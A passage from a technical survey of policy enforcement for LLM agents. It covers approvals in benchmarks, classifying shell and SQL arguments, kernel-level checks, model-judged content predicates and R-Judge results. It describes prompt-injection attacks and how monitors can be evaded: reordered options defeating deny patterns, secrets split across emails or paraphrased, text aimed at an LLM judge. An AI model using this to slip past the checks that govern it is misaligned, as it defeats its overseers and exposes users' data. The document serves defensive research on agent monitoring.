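An approval responds to something the agent has proposed. In AgentDojo, the user writes only one message, at the start, so the runs can't contain approvals and no search method could find one.

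STAC allows several user messages. Searching them for a loose list of approval words raised the number of chains with an apparent approval from 6 to 70, and a stricter search found 39. However, only 3 chains had the approval before the harmful step, where it could have affected the verdict. STAC's attacks work by getting the agent to take that step without returning to the user.

In τ-bench, 1,039 runs contained words of permission before the changing call, at rates from 46.5% to 65.4% across two domains and two models. The words always followed a message in which the agent made no tool call, so Kekatos and colleagues interpret them as answers to a proposal. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a map based only on tool names would have missed all of these permissions.

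Of the τ-bench runs, 88.7% contain a changing call, and about 59% of those had a recognised approval. In the rest, either the agent didn't ask or the search missed the customer's answer. An enforcer using the same patterns would have blocked the change in both cases. The census doesn't test whether the customer's words identify what they approved, so fewer runs might satisfy a policy like P1.

The interaction protocol therefore matters more than the log format. A log's approval column stays empty if the user has no chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure attack detection on τ-bench because it contains no labelled attacks. They suggest that a benchmark with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks would be the most useful addition.

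### Consent in the original request

When the user sends only one message, the request in it is the only consent available. Palumbo and colleagues treat that request as consent in FORGE's provenance policy for AgentDojo. The operator assigns each consequential tool an effect class, such as deletion or cancellation, and the policy blocks a call unless the user's original request asks for that effect. Text from tool results can't supply this consent.

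A request to delete one file shouldn't permit the deletion of others, so most calls also need an authorised target. The user may name the target or give a rule for choosing it, such as "the largest file". For that rule, FORGE finds the largest file in the tool's listing and compares it with the call's argument. After the deletion, a fresh listing has a different largest file, so the agent could keep deleting files. To prevent this, FORGE also blocks the call if any listing in the context has a different largest file.

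The policy can only check the selection criteria that its writers anticipated. In three attacked runs without AgentDojo's repeated-prompt defence, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in Paris. The booking matched the dates the user had requested, but the policy didn't check the user's price limit or preference for high ratings. Inferring permission from the request also reduced the completion of benign tasks. With the repeated prompt, agents completed 83.7% of these tasks without FORGE and 62.5% with it, although the policy's other provenance rules contributed to the drop.

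### Timestamps and the twelve-field schema

The benchmarks lack real timestamps as well as approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found that AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record only the order of calls, so the 24-hour limits in P1 and P3 can't be tested on them. Using call numbers as timestamps doesn't help, because "within 24" would then mean within 24 calls.

They tested time limits on artificial traces instead. One policy, for example, allows at most two adjustments of a device within six hours. MonPoly gave the correct verdict on all 1,400 traces. But since the same people wrote the policies and the traces, this only confirms that the operators work as defined.

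None of the three collections records structured state either, such as an account balance before and after a call. Even the recipient of an action is recoverable in only 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC chains. For the bank, the twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues want benchmarks to record would support the following checks:

| Fields | What a policy can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
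| `tool`, `action` | the type of action | no transfers at all |
| `object`, `recipient` | whether two events concern the same thing | the approval and the transfer name the same payee |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | where a value came from and whether to trust that source | P2, with known payees only from the bank's own records |
| `actor`, `approval_id` | who approved and which approval a call relies on | the customer approved, and each approval covers one payment |
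| `timestamp` | elapsed time | the 24-hour limits in P1 and P3 |
| `session_id` | whether an event belongs to the current session | the payee was known before the session began |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | stored facts and how a call changed them | the balance covers the payment, and a freeze took effect |

The software that runs a benchmark can read these values when the agent calls a tool, so recording them should take little extra work. Most policies need several groups at once. For example, P1 needs the action, the recipient, the approval and the time.

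P1 also needs the amount, because without it an approval for 200 euros would be indistinguishable from one for 2,000. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that approvals name the exact payee and amount, but the amount is not among the twelve fields. A benchmark could store it as part of the action or in the record that `approval_id` refers to.

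## Commands, queries and code passed as arguments

The bank's map turns each call to `run_command` into a single event, command(x), and the bank forbids that event because the map doesn't distinguish commands that move money from those that don't. This also stops the assistant from searching files or preparing statements in the shell. To allow some commands, the bank needs a map that classifies each command string by what the shell will do with it. Tools that accept a database query or a Python program have the same problem.

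### What the text leaves open

A command's effect often depends on information outside its text. `rm -r "$DIR"` deletes whatever directory the variable `DIR` names at that moment, and `python3 report.py` runs a file that the agent may have just changed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which rebuilds a software project by following instructions in a file called a Makefile. The same command can delete old build products in one workspace and the source code and its history in another. A checker that reads only the command has to treat both cases alike.

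Reading the files as well would help, but no method works for every script. Suppose a program D could read any script and correctly determine whether it makes a payment. For any calculation Q that makes no payments, one can write a script that runs Q and then pays one euro. This script makes a payment if and only if Q finishes, so D could determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others don't.

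The theorem rules out a map that classifies every script correctly, but a map can still classify `ls reports` or a simple database query correctly and label everything else "unknown". Such a map is useful if it labels few of the agent's ordinary commands "unknown".

### Matching patterns

The simplest map compares the string with patterns. In Claude Code, a user can allow `git log *`, where the star stands for any text, or deny `git push *`. According to Anthropic's documentation, patterns that restrict a command's arguments are fragile. Its example is a rule meant to limit `curl`, which fetches web addresses, to GitHub. The rule doesn't match if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with `https` or is in a variable.

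As with account numbers, a missed match does more damage in a deny rule than in an allow rule. The documentation warns that a deny rule isn't a security boundary around the program.

A pattern can also match harmless calls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) scans tool arguments with 22 patterns for known attacks. The scan flagged six of 500 benign calls, all SQL database queries with an OR in their condition. The pattern they matched targets attackers who insert an OR into a query that a programmer wrote. It is poorly suited to queries written entirely by a model, because the model may need an OR for ordinary reasons.

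Pattern matching lets a controller suppress the command as a whole before the shell starts. In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues similarly treat an agent's run of Python code as one coarse event, PythonREPL, and narrow their rules with predicates such as `is_destructive_cmd`.

### One event per operation

A parser turns the string into a syntax tree, which separates the individual commands, their arguments, the operators that join them and the redirections to files. The map can then emit an event for each operation it recognises, such as exec(program), read(file) or write(file).

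Claude Code does part of this. It splits a compound command and runs it without asking the user only if every part is permitted, while a deny rule applies if any part matches. It also checks the target of a redirection as if the agent were reading or writing that file directly.

The event depends on the program's options and the commands run before it, as well as the program's name. `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it also removes them, so Claude Code asks the user about that form. Commands that are harmless separately can also be riskier together. Changing the directory is harmless, and so are many `git` commands, but `git` may run programs stored in the new directory, so Claude Code asks about this combination too.

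*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that parses each shell command, looks up its programs in a lexicon of risk classes and resolves the file paths. It distinguishes reading from writing, so displaying `/etc/os-release` counts as low risk, while appending a line to `/etc/profile`, which the system runs at login, counts as high. The checker adds up the evidence, then allows the command, denies it or passes it to a language model.

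Removing the syntax tree lowered CARE's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection) by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 17.0 for the path analysis and 26.7 for the lexicon. The results therefore depend mostly on the lexicon's descriptions of what each program does, which somebody has to write. CARE also checks each command in isolation, so it can't enforce a policy like P1, although its intermediate results would be usable as events.

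The shell receives the whole line at once, so more detailed events don't give the enforcer finer control. If a policy forbids one of three operations in the line, the enforcer has to refuse the whole line before it starts, and the model can then propose the other two again.

### Refusing what the map cannot read

A command that the map can't parse must not produce an empty set of events, for the same reason that a malformed IBAN must not. Claude Code asks the user whenever it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. CARE denies an unparseable command only if it also contains high-risk words. Claude Code's rule is safer, but asking the user may not filter out much. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

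The bank could instead define a small subset of the shell language. It might contain ten programs with known options, literal arguments, pipes and redirections, but no variables, loops or nested commands. Any command outside the subset becomes the event opaque(x), and the policy □ ∀x. ¬opaque(x) blocks it before the shell starts. The agent can't run most scripts, but the bank can now replace its ban on all commands with a ban on those it can't interpret.

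### A shell line and a database update

Suppose the assistant proposes this harmless line, which copies a customer's payments to a new file and summarises them:

`grep "Miller" payments.csv > out/miller.csv && python3 summarise.py out/miller.csv`

In a second call, to a database tool, it proposes an update that changes the amount of every scheduled payment to payee 17:

`UPDATE scheduled_payments SET amount = 200 WHERE payee_id = 17`

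The map can extract the following events:

| Part of the text | Events | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| `grep "Miller" payments.csv` | exec(grep), read(payments.csv) | none, if `grep` is the standard program |
| `> out/miller.csv` | write(out/miller.csv) | none, if the path is not a link |
| `&&` | none | whether the second half will run |
| `python3 summarise.py out/miller.csv` | exec(python3), read(summarise.py), opaque(summarise.py) | everything the script does, including whether it overwrites its argument |
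| `UPDATE … SET amount = 200` | db_write(scheduled_payments, amount) | other changes that the database makes automatically |
| `WHERE payee_id = 17` | db_read(scheduled_payments, payee_id) | how many payments change, and which account receives them |

These events describe what the line may do. If `grep` finds no match, it exits with a failure status and Python never starts, so the enforcer should treat exec(python3) as a candidate event until it happens.

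We can decide whether the first half of the line obeys a policy that confines writes to `out/`, but not whether the script does. If the bank has reviewed the script, the map can identify it by a hash of its contents and emit a known event instead of opaque(summarise.py). The hash must also cover every other file the script loads.

The update's text names the table and the column, but P1 needs a payee and an amount. The amount is in the text here, but it would not be if the update used `SET amount = amount * 2`. The account number and the number of affected payments are only in the database.

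The bank can obtain them by running the update inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies or cancels together. Databases such as PostgreSQL can return the changed rows. The enforcer then emits scheduled(p, a) for each row, looks for a matching approval, and either commits the transaction or rolls it back. Each update is therefore suppressible after the statement has run but before its changes become permanent. The enforcer may still miss some changes, because a trigger (code that the database runs automatically after a change) may alter other tables, whose rows the statement doesn't return. If a trigger contacts an outside service, a rollback doesn't reverse that either.

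SQL is easier to map than shell commands because a simple query names its tables and columns. *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that parses each generated query and denies it if it refers to a table the user may not read. The system can also add conditions to a query, for example to limit the assistant to its own customer's rows. In enforcement theory, this means that the enforcer suppresses the original query and causes the modified one.

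*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) sets access rules by how a query uses a column. A hidden column may not appear anywhere in a query, while an aggregate-only column may appear only inside a count, a sum or an average. A bank that wants to permit average balances but not individual ones therefore needs the read event to include the column's role as an argument.

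### Narrow tools with typed arguments

The bank can avoid much of this analysis by replacing general tools with specific ones. The assistant could get `export_payments(customer, month)` instead of a shell, and `change_scheduled_payment(id, amount)` instead of arbitrary SQL. Each call then corresponds to one known action, which the enforcer can stop individually before it runs. The map needs one line per tool, as for `send_money`.

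In its documentation, Anthropic recommends replacing `curl` with a narrower tool. A user can deny `curl` and similar programs and allow Claude Code's WebFetch tool for chosen domains. WebFetch adds no protection if a more general tool remains available, so Anthropic suggests combining these rules with a network restriction.

A tool with a narrow name can still have broad effects. `run_tests()` takes no arguments, but it runs whatever tests are in the project, including any that the agent has just written. The bank's export tool is safer because the agent can't change its code. The main drawback is inflexibility, since somebody has to write a new tool whenever customers ask for something the existing ones can't do.

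### Events from the operating system

An enforcer that can't predict a command's effects can still intercept them as they happen. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A checker in the kernel receives these requests from the shell, scripts and every program they start.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, enforce policies at this level on Linux. One rule lets an agent commit code only if the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. In MFOTL, it would be

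□ (commit → (¬edit S tests_passed))

The kernel reports an edit when a process writes to a source file, and tests_passed when the test program ends without an error. It also reports a commit made inside a script, where a tool-call checker would receive only the script's name.

ActPlane can respond in three ways. `block` refuses a system call before it takes effect, which makes that operation suppressible. `kill` ends the process after the operation, so it prevents only later operations by that process. With `notify`, the event is only observable. Even `block` does not undo earlier steps of the same command. In the bank's shell line, `out/miller.csv` already exists when the kernel stops the script.

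Kernel events are exact but reveal less about what the agent is doing. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, notes that a kernel monitor records `connect()` and `write()` rather than "send email" or "query database". A payment appears as a connection to a server and some encrypted data, so the kernel can't evaluate P1 any better than a network proxy can, and the bank still has to enforce P1 at the payment server.

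Even file permissions take some work to translate into rules about system calls. *ClawLess* (2026), which enforces read and write permissions this way, points out that `open` and `openat` do nearly the same thing, and that one system call may need different permissions depending on its arguments. However, the system-call interface is stable, so the mapping needs few changes once it exists.

Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 software projects. The researchers' kernel events could express 45% of the policies. Another 38% required reading file contents, which ActPlane doesn't cover, and the remaining 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style.

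According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, permission rules apply before any tool runs, while the kernel's sandbox covers shell commands and all their child processes but not the built-in Read tool. Someone who wants to protect a file therefore has to configure both the rules and the sandbox.

*AgentKernel* (2026) connects the levels more directly. A check of the tool call produces a list of permitted operations, which the kernel starts enforcing before the tool's process begins. For the bank's shell line, the list could let the process read `payments.csv` and the files Python needs, and write to `out/`, but not open network connections. The map still can't classify what `summarise.py` does, but the script can't do anything outside the list.

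The kernel's refusals need to come with an explanation, because a program normally receives only an error code. When Zheng and colleagues removed ActPlane's messages, agents complied after 31.4% of the detected violations, compared with 97.7% when they received the rule's reason. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, 675 of 2,051 trials in one setting contained at least one denied operation. Trials with any network denials averaged 10.5 of them, while trials with any denials for missing privileges averaged 1.4 of those. Some denials may come from ordinary programs retrying automatically, so the count doesn't show how often the model tried again.

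### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues' checker, Caper, runs a command before deciding whether to accept its results. It first saves the state of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, then runs the command there with the network switched off. It records file changes, attempted connections and reads of protected files, and gives a short report to a language model. If the model approves, the container keeps the new state and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and returns a reason.

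This makes it possible to suppress all of the command's local changes together and withhold its output. Anything the command has already sent out of the container can't be undone, so the method doesn't work for a command meant to pay somebody over the network.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked one of the twins. Without Caper's report of the command's observed effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the command and its files reduced harm as much as observing them did, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

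The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, so most of the delay comes from the language model. A bank could pass the observed file events to a temporal policy instead of the model, at least for rules that don't require judgement. However, one run shows only what the command did that time, so a script that may behave differently later needs to be checked again.

### How often legitimate commands are blocked

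The studies count errors on very different samples:

| Check | Harmful cases caught | Legitimate cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns, in the tests by Liu and colleagues | 38 of 220 | 0 of 329 |
| CARE without a language model | 167 of 220 | 6 of 329 |
| CARE with a language model | 167 of 220 | 3 of 329 |
| AEGIS | 48 of 48 | 6 of 500 |
| Caper | 86 of 102 | 1 of 102 |
| tool-level patterns, in the tests by Zheng and colleagues | 38 of 114 | 28 of 76 |
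| ActPlane | 86 of 114 | 18 of 76 |

The rates in the last two rows are high partly because Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose legitimate runs that come close to a violation. They also count a harmful case as caught only if the agent complied afterwards. A language model translated the policies into rules, and overly broad rules caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 errors. AEGIS's perfect detection rate was measured on a small set of known attack types that Yuan and colleagues selected themselves.

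Small samples can also make a check look better than it is. *Parallax* (2026) reports no false blocks on 50 legitimate actions in its default setting, but the true rate could still be about 6%. With a text classifier active for every type of action, the system blocked 18 of the 50. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because it was trained on prompt-injection text, not tool-call arguments.

If a checker wrongly blocks 1% of commands and its errors are independent, an agent that runs 100 commands has a 63% chance of at least one false block. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 300 tasks with up to five turns each. CARE refused four times and left the completion rate at 65.3%, the same as without a checker. Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier, refused 529 times, and completion fell to 49.3%.

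### Programs that call tools

Some agents write a short program that calls tools, rather than requesting one call at a time. For the bank, it might contain this loop:

`for s in suppliers: send_money(s.iban, s.amount, "March")`

The program's text doesn't contain the payees or the amounts, and the number of payments depends on the list. But the enforcer doesn't need to predict them if the interpreter, the software that executes the program, pauses at every call to `send_money`. The arguments then have exact values, so the map can emit an ordinary transfer(p, a) event, and the enforcer can check P1 and suppress that individual payment just before it happens.

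*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes CaMeL as running the model's plan through an interpreter that enforces policies. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of how companies could use the system, plans are written in a restricted subset of Python, and the checks on each tool call consider where its data came from. The interpreter itself passes values between variables, so it can record their origin directly, whereas PACT infers it from text.

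This requires tool calls to be the program's only way to affect the outside world. An ordinary Python interpreter doesn't ensure this, so running the code in one brings back the problem of `run_command`. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises features that the restricted subset inherits from Python, such as dynamic types and reflection, which lets a program inspect or change itself while running. It recommends a language designed for security instead.

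Checking calls one by one also means a program can stop halfway. If the third supplier has no approval, the enforcer refuses that payment after the first two have already gone out. The interpreter could return the refusal as an error, but the program might catch the error and continue with the fourth supplier. If the bank wants either all the payments or none to go out, `send_money` can place them in a queue, and the enforcer can check the complete list after the program ends and before the bank releases any money.

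## Natural-language arguments and predicates judged by a model

The enforcer can sometimes find out what a command does by running it first. This doesn't work for the body of an email, because what matters is what the text means to its reader. Suppose the bank forbids its assistant to disclose account balances to outsiders:

□ ∀r,b. send(r, b) → ¬discloses_balance(b)

Here send(r, b) is an email with body b to an outside recipient r. The policy has a typing because the enforcer can suppress the email and send(r, b) guards both variables. The typing rules place no conditions on discloses_balance, so whether the policy protects anyone depends on how the map evaluates that predicate.

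Kekatos and colleagues call such policies content-semantic and say that a monitor cannot check them from the types, order and values of actions.

### Why the answer isn't fixed

Code can decide transfer(p, a) by reading two fields of a tool call. Nobody can write a similar rule for discloses_balance, because it depends on the conversation and on what the recipient already knows, as well as on the message body b. The body "Yes." reveals something about the balance if the recipient asked whether it exceeds 10,000 euros, but not if they asked whether the office is open. The number 12,480 may be a balance or an invoice number.

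A model judging a predicate such as is_refund(subject) also needs facts from the account's history. A payment with the subject "Refund March" is a refund only if the payee paid the customer earlier. The planted email in the AgentDojo run contained a request for "the March difference", which could describe a refund, a late payment or a fraud.

Paraphrases are also hard to judge. "There's a little over twelve thousand left" gives the balance approximately, and two careful people may disagree about whether that counts as disclosure. Fact-checkers have the same problem when they decide whether a new claim repeats one they have already checked. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, found that automated systems routinely match claims without a stated criterion for when two claims mean the same thing. Most of these systems also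 don't record whether a reworded claim would have received the same verdict. Some rewrite a claim so that it makes sense on its own, which would turn "Yes." into "The balance exceeds 10,000 euros." This resolves references but doesn't settle details such as the period or quantity the claim refers to.

An agent can also spread a disclosure over several calls. If one email contains "12" and the next "480", checking each body separately misses the disclosure. To catch it, the map would have to join all messages to the same recipient and judge them together, so the text grows with every email.

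A check that works correctly on each message can still miss what the messages reveal together. In the OpenClaw test by Palumbo and colleagues, the user's assistant is allowed to tell a manager when the user is busy but not why. If the manager asks every week and the user is always busy on Tuesday mornings, the manager may guess that the user has a regular medical appointment, even though every answer contained only times.

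### Five emails and four checks

The table shows four checks applied to invented emails from the bank's assistant to an outsider. The assistant has already looked up the balance of 12,480 euros in the first four cases but not in the last.

| Body | Discloses the balance? | Flag every email | Flag if the agent has read the balance | Flag amounts in euros | Ask a model about the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
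| "The balance is 12,480 euros." | yes | flags | flags | flags | should flag |
| "There's a little over twelve thousand left." | roughly | flags | flags | misses | will probably flag |
| "Yes.", in reply to "Is it above 10,000?" | partly | flags | flags | misses | can't tell without the question |
| "Your invoice comes to 90 euros." | no | flags | flags | flags | should pass |
| "We open at nine." | no | flags | passes | passes | should pass |

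Flagging every email amounts to dropping the body from the event, as Kekatos and colleagues do in their five generic policies. They estimate that about 29% of the attacks in STAC depend on content, for example because the agent writes harmful text or wrongly trusts a tool's result. The policies can flag such an attack only by detecting the delivery of the text. They flagged 72.8% of the chains with a structural intended failure and 71.8% of all chains, which implies a rate of roughly 69% for the content-dependent ones.

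The policies therefore did almost as well on attacks they couldn't interpret, probably because an agent usually has to send a harmful text for it to do damage. They would also have flagged a harmless message sent with the same tool. On AgentDojo, the export policy alone flagged 27.9% of successful attacks and 10.6% of benign runs. It was the only policy to flag 491 of the attacks, and no other policy had as many that it alone flagged.

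Some harmful texts never go through a sending tool. The policies missed 136 STAC chains, whose last steps belong to none of the five risk classes. In some of these chains, the agent appends text to an existing document.

Judging the email by what the agent has read also avoids interpreting the body. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a small file system with four levels of secrecy. One of their policies follows the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic scheme for protecting military secrets. It lets an agent read only files at or below its clearance and email only recipients whose clearance is at least as high as its own. In five attack runs with an agent that had top-secret clearance, FORGE blocked all nine attempts to email an outsider. In five benign runs, the agent could still send a report to a colleague. The attack used a single planted text, so the test shows that the rule works as designed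 but doesn't measure how often it would stop other attacks.

The same rule would stop a top-secret agent from emailing an outsider the office's opening hours. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similarly cautious policy on AgentDojo, taken from an earlier information-flow system called FIDES. It forbids consequential calls once untrusted text is in the agent's context, and it forbids disclosures to recipients without clearance. When this policy was combined with the benchmark's repeated prompt, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. However, agents completed only 33.2% of benign tasks, compared with 62.5% under FORGE's policy, which checks the origin of individual arguments.

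Patterns suit secrets with a fixed form, such as IBANs and access keys. ContrAgent supports them on the model's input and output as well as on tool arguments and results. The bank could also search for the exact balance, which the enforcer has from the lookup, to avoid flagging the invoice for 90 euros. But a model that writes the amount in words gets past both patterns, even by accident.

### A language model inside a Datalog rule

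The OpenClaw policy uses one of FORGE's outside functions, `llm_check`, to keep the reasons for the user's absences private. It denies an action if all of these conditions hold:

- The action delivers one agent's reply to another.
- The reply comes from the user's personal agent.
- The agent that asked is not the personal agent itself.
- A language model finds that the text explains specific reasons for being unavailable, rather than just stating times.

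Ordinary code decides the first three conditions. The model answers one question about one string, and the question lists what to look for: medical appointments, personal events, family obligations, emotional state or any named activity. That question is much easier to answer consistently than "Does this text reveal anything private?"

This rule blocked the first reply in the OpenClaw scenario and passed the second, but one successful exchange doesn't show how often `llm_check` is right. Palumbo and colleagues call this kind of enforcement "inherently probabilistic". They note that even one doctor's appointment that the check misses is a breach of privacy, and they consider the error rate under attack an open problem.

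In a comparison with other systems, they also credit FORGE with deterministic enforcement, which they define as guarantees that adversarial inputs can't bypass. That is fair for the OpenClaw rule that requires a vice president's approval, but it isn't true of the rule with `llm_check`, because a cleverly worded reply may get past the model.

The direction of the question matters when the model fails to answer. If the call to the model timed out and the program simply recorded no answer, the rule wouldn't fire and the reply would go out. A bank should instead ask whether the text is free of the forbidden information and require a positive answer. In MFOTL, this gives a policy of the same form as P2:

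□ ∀r,b. send(r, b) → ♦ judged_clean(r, b)

The map emits judged_clean(r, b) only when the model has cleared this exact text for this recipient, so if the agent changes one character, the new text needs a new judgement. An old judgement may still be wrong for a short text such as "Yes.", because a body that was harmless as the answer to one question may be harmful as the answer to the next. The bank can prevent this by numbering its drafts and including the number in both events. Like approved, judged_clean should be only observable, so that the enforcer can't supply the judgement.

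Many classifiers return a score instead of yes or no, so the map has to compare the score with a threshold to produce an event. A text that barely passes then counts the same as one that is obviously harmless. Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending FORGE so that uncertainty carries through to the decision.

### What the proof still covers

With this policy, the soundness proof guarantees that no email leaves the bank unless the model has cleared it. The bank wants no email to disclose a balance, and the proof doesn't guarantee that. If the model wrongly clears a text, the customer's balance leaks even though the trace obeys the policy. If it wrongly rejects one, the enforcer blocks an email that the bank wanted to allow. Of FORGE's two conditions, complete mediation still holds, but faithful observation now depends on the model's accuracy.

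A model may also give different answers to the same text, but the abstraction map has to be deterministic. The enforcer can restore determinism by querying the model once and storing the answer with the question and the model's version. An auditor who replays the trace then gets the same verdicts, because the replay reads the stored answers. The stored answers don't cover new texts, so if the provider updates the model, the bank's policy may in effect change without anyone editing it.

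Xiao and colleagues measured this variation on SOPBench by repeating each experiment three times. ContrAgent's results varied by at most 0.4 percentage points per domain. Results varied by 2 to 4 points when compliance depended on a model, either because the agent had the procedure in its prompt or because a second model judged each call. The variation is small compared with the differences between the methods, but it means the same call may be allowed in one run and blocked in another.

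A more serious weakness is that an attacker may have influenced the text the judge reads. An attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to phrase a secret as a riddle, or to include a sentence aimed at the judge. Code that counts transfers isn't vulnerable to such wording. FORGE's separation limits the damage, because code still determines who may query whom and the model can affect only one condition.

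Model calls are also slow compared with an enforcer's other checks. On AgentDojo, Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent's check takes 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with about 50 milliseconds for a prompt-injection classifier and about 500 for a language model that selects the permitted tools. On SOPBench, a second model that judged every call added a median of 1.34 seconds per task, while ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds. A half-second delay hardly matters for an email, but it would matter for a chat reply that the application checks sentence by sentence. The enforcer can make fewer model calls by first evaluating the conditions that don't need a model. With the OpenClaw rule, most actions would then require no model call.

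Accuracy is harder to determine because the available figures mostly describe whole systems. The same prompt-injection classifier reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.95%, but the share of benign tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 41.9%. These rates also reflect the agent's behaviour after the classifier intervened, so they don't measure how often a predicate such as discloses_balance is correct on individual messages.

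The SOPBench test in which Xiao and colleagues corrected one predicate doesn't show this either, because ContrAgent reads that predicate directly from the trace. They expect correct evaluation to matter more for predicates about content. To measure how accurately a model judges such a predicate, a bank could have several people answer one narrow question about each of a few hundred real emails, check how often they agree, and then compare the model's answers with theirs. It should repeat the test with paraphrased and split versions of the emails, because a model that scores well on the originals may still miss texts written to avoid detection.

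### Replacing the text with a field

The bank can often avoid judging text by asking the agent for the relevant fact in a structured form. Instead of interpreting the subject line of a payment, it could offer a tool `refund(transaction, amount)` and look up the payee itself. The map then emits refund(t, p, a), meaning that amount a goes back to p for transaction t, and the lookup of past transactions produces received(t, p, b), meaning that p originally paid b. The policy is

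□ ∀t,p,a. refund(t, p, a) → ♦ ∃b. (received(t, p, b) ∧ a ≤ b)

This policy checks that p made the payment and that the refund is no larger than the payment. Two partial refunds could still add up to more than the original amount, so the bank would also need a running total. The application can write the subject line from the same fields, so the agent has no free text to fill in.

The retail tool that cancels an order has an argument for the reason, which must be one of two allowed values. This makes the value easy to check, but an agent could pick whichever reason gets the cancellation accepted. FORGE's policy therefore also requires that the customer stated the reason or confirmed one the agent proposed. In the τ²-bench runs, FORGE blocked 11 calls because the customer had done neither.

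Checking the field against the customer's words still requires some interpretation, which raises the same difficulties as it does for approvals. But the checker now only has to decide whether the customer gave one of two reasons. If the field is an identifier, as in the refund policy, the checker can verify it against the bank's records without interpreting any text.

This approach works less well when the agent's job is to write text. An assistant that answers customers' emails, for example, can't replace its replies with a form. The bank could still have the application handle the riskiest parts. For instance, the model could write a placeholder for the balance, which the application fills in only if the recipient is the account holder. The model never needs to see the balance, so it can't disclose it in other words unless another tool shows it the number.

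### Two results on R-Judge

Of the 571 records in R-Judge, 301 are unsafe. The five generic policies caught few of them, while ContrAgent did much better with contracts that Xiao and colleagues derived from R-Judge's own list of ten risk types. The table adds a trivial checker that flags every record. The F1 scores in the first two rows and the approximate share of safe records that ContrAgent flagged were calculated from the published counts.

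| Checker | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags everything | 100% | 100% | 69.0% |
| five generic policies | 23.6% | 16.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | not given | not given | 74.4% |
| human baseline | not given | not given | about 89% |
| ContrAgent | 87.0% | about 3% | 91.8% |

More than half of the records are unsafe, which makes a high F1 easier to reach than it looks. GPT-4o's 74.4% is only five points above the trivial checker. ContrAgent's result is much stronger, and according to Xiao and colleagues, only AgentAuditor did better. AgentAuditor uses a Gemini 2 model as a judge and gives the judge access to a memory of earlier cases.

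The generic policies missed 230 unsafe records and ContrAgent missed only about 39, so ContrAgent must have caught at least 190 that the generic policies missed. Both studies describe the records they missed as semantic, but a fixed check must be able to catch some of those 190. Kekatos and colleagues' result on R-Judge shows the limit of five policies that see only a tool's name. They overgeneralize when they treat it as a limit on structural monitoring in general and expect any rule-based checker of single calls to do no better.

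One example from Kekatos and colleagues supports this reading. In a smart-home record, the agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to the front door without the owner's consent. The generic policies don't flag this, and the keyword map lists `grant` as a word that marks an approval. They then wrote a policy requiring consent before a permanent grant, and MonPoly reported the violation. It could detect the violation from an argument and a missing event, without anyone having to interpret prose.

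More specific policies therefore explain part of the difference. ContrAgent's policies came from a description of the risks in the benchmark, whereas the generic policies came from ordinary English verbs such as "delete" and "send". ContrAgent's text patterns can also match arguments, results and messages. Either advantage could account for many of the additional catches, and the reported score doesn't separate their effects.

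It's less clear how ContrAgent flags so few safe records. Xiao and colleagues attribute the result mainly to one contract, which requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula they print for this contract has no condition about untrusted content. It forbids sending until a confirmation has occurred, which is nearly the same as the generic export policy. Kekatos and colleagues found approval tools in only 2 of the 571 records and no confirmations by users. With so few confirmations, the printed formula would flag almost every record in which the agent sends something, including many safe ones. ContrAgent's precision of 97.0% must therefore depend on how it decides which content is untrusted, or on other contracts.

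That decision may involve knowledge of the benchmark. On AgentDojo, ContrAgent's set of legitimate targets came partly from the reference solutions. For R-Judge, Xiao and colleagues built the library with a language model's help and reviewed it by hand. They report an average over several trials. A fixed library gives the same verdicts on the same records every time, so something must have varied between trials, perhaps the model's version of the contracts. The score is above the human baseline, which also suggests that the contracts may partly follow the benchmark's labelling conventions. A bank shouldn't expect 91.8% from contracts written for its own risks, though none of this makes the result wrong.

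Both studies also scored finished records. An enforcer has to decide before a message goes out, so it can't use anything that appears later in the record.

Two experiments would help settle what the difference measures. One is to write contracts from nine of the ten risk types and test them on the tenth, which would show how much the contracts depend on knowing the risks in advance. The other is to run the generic policies and ContrAgent on the same records and read the 190 or more that only ContrAgent caught, to see whether a specific argument, a text pattern or a missing event revealed each one.

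## How a wrong event changes the verdict

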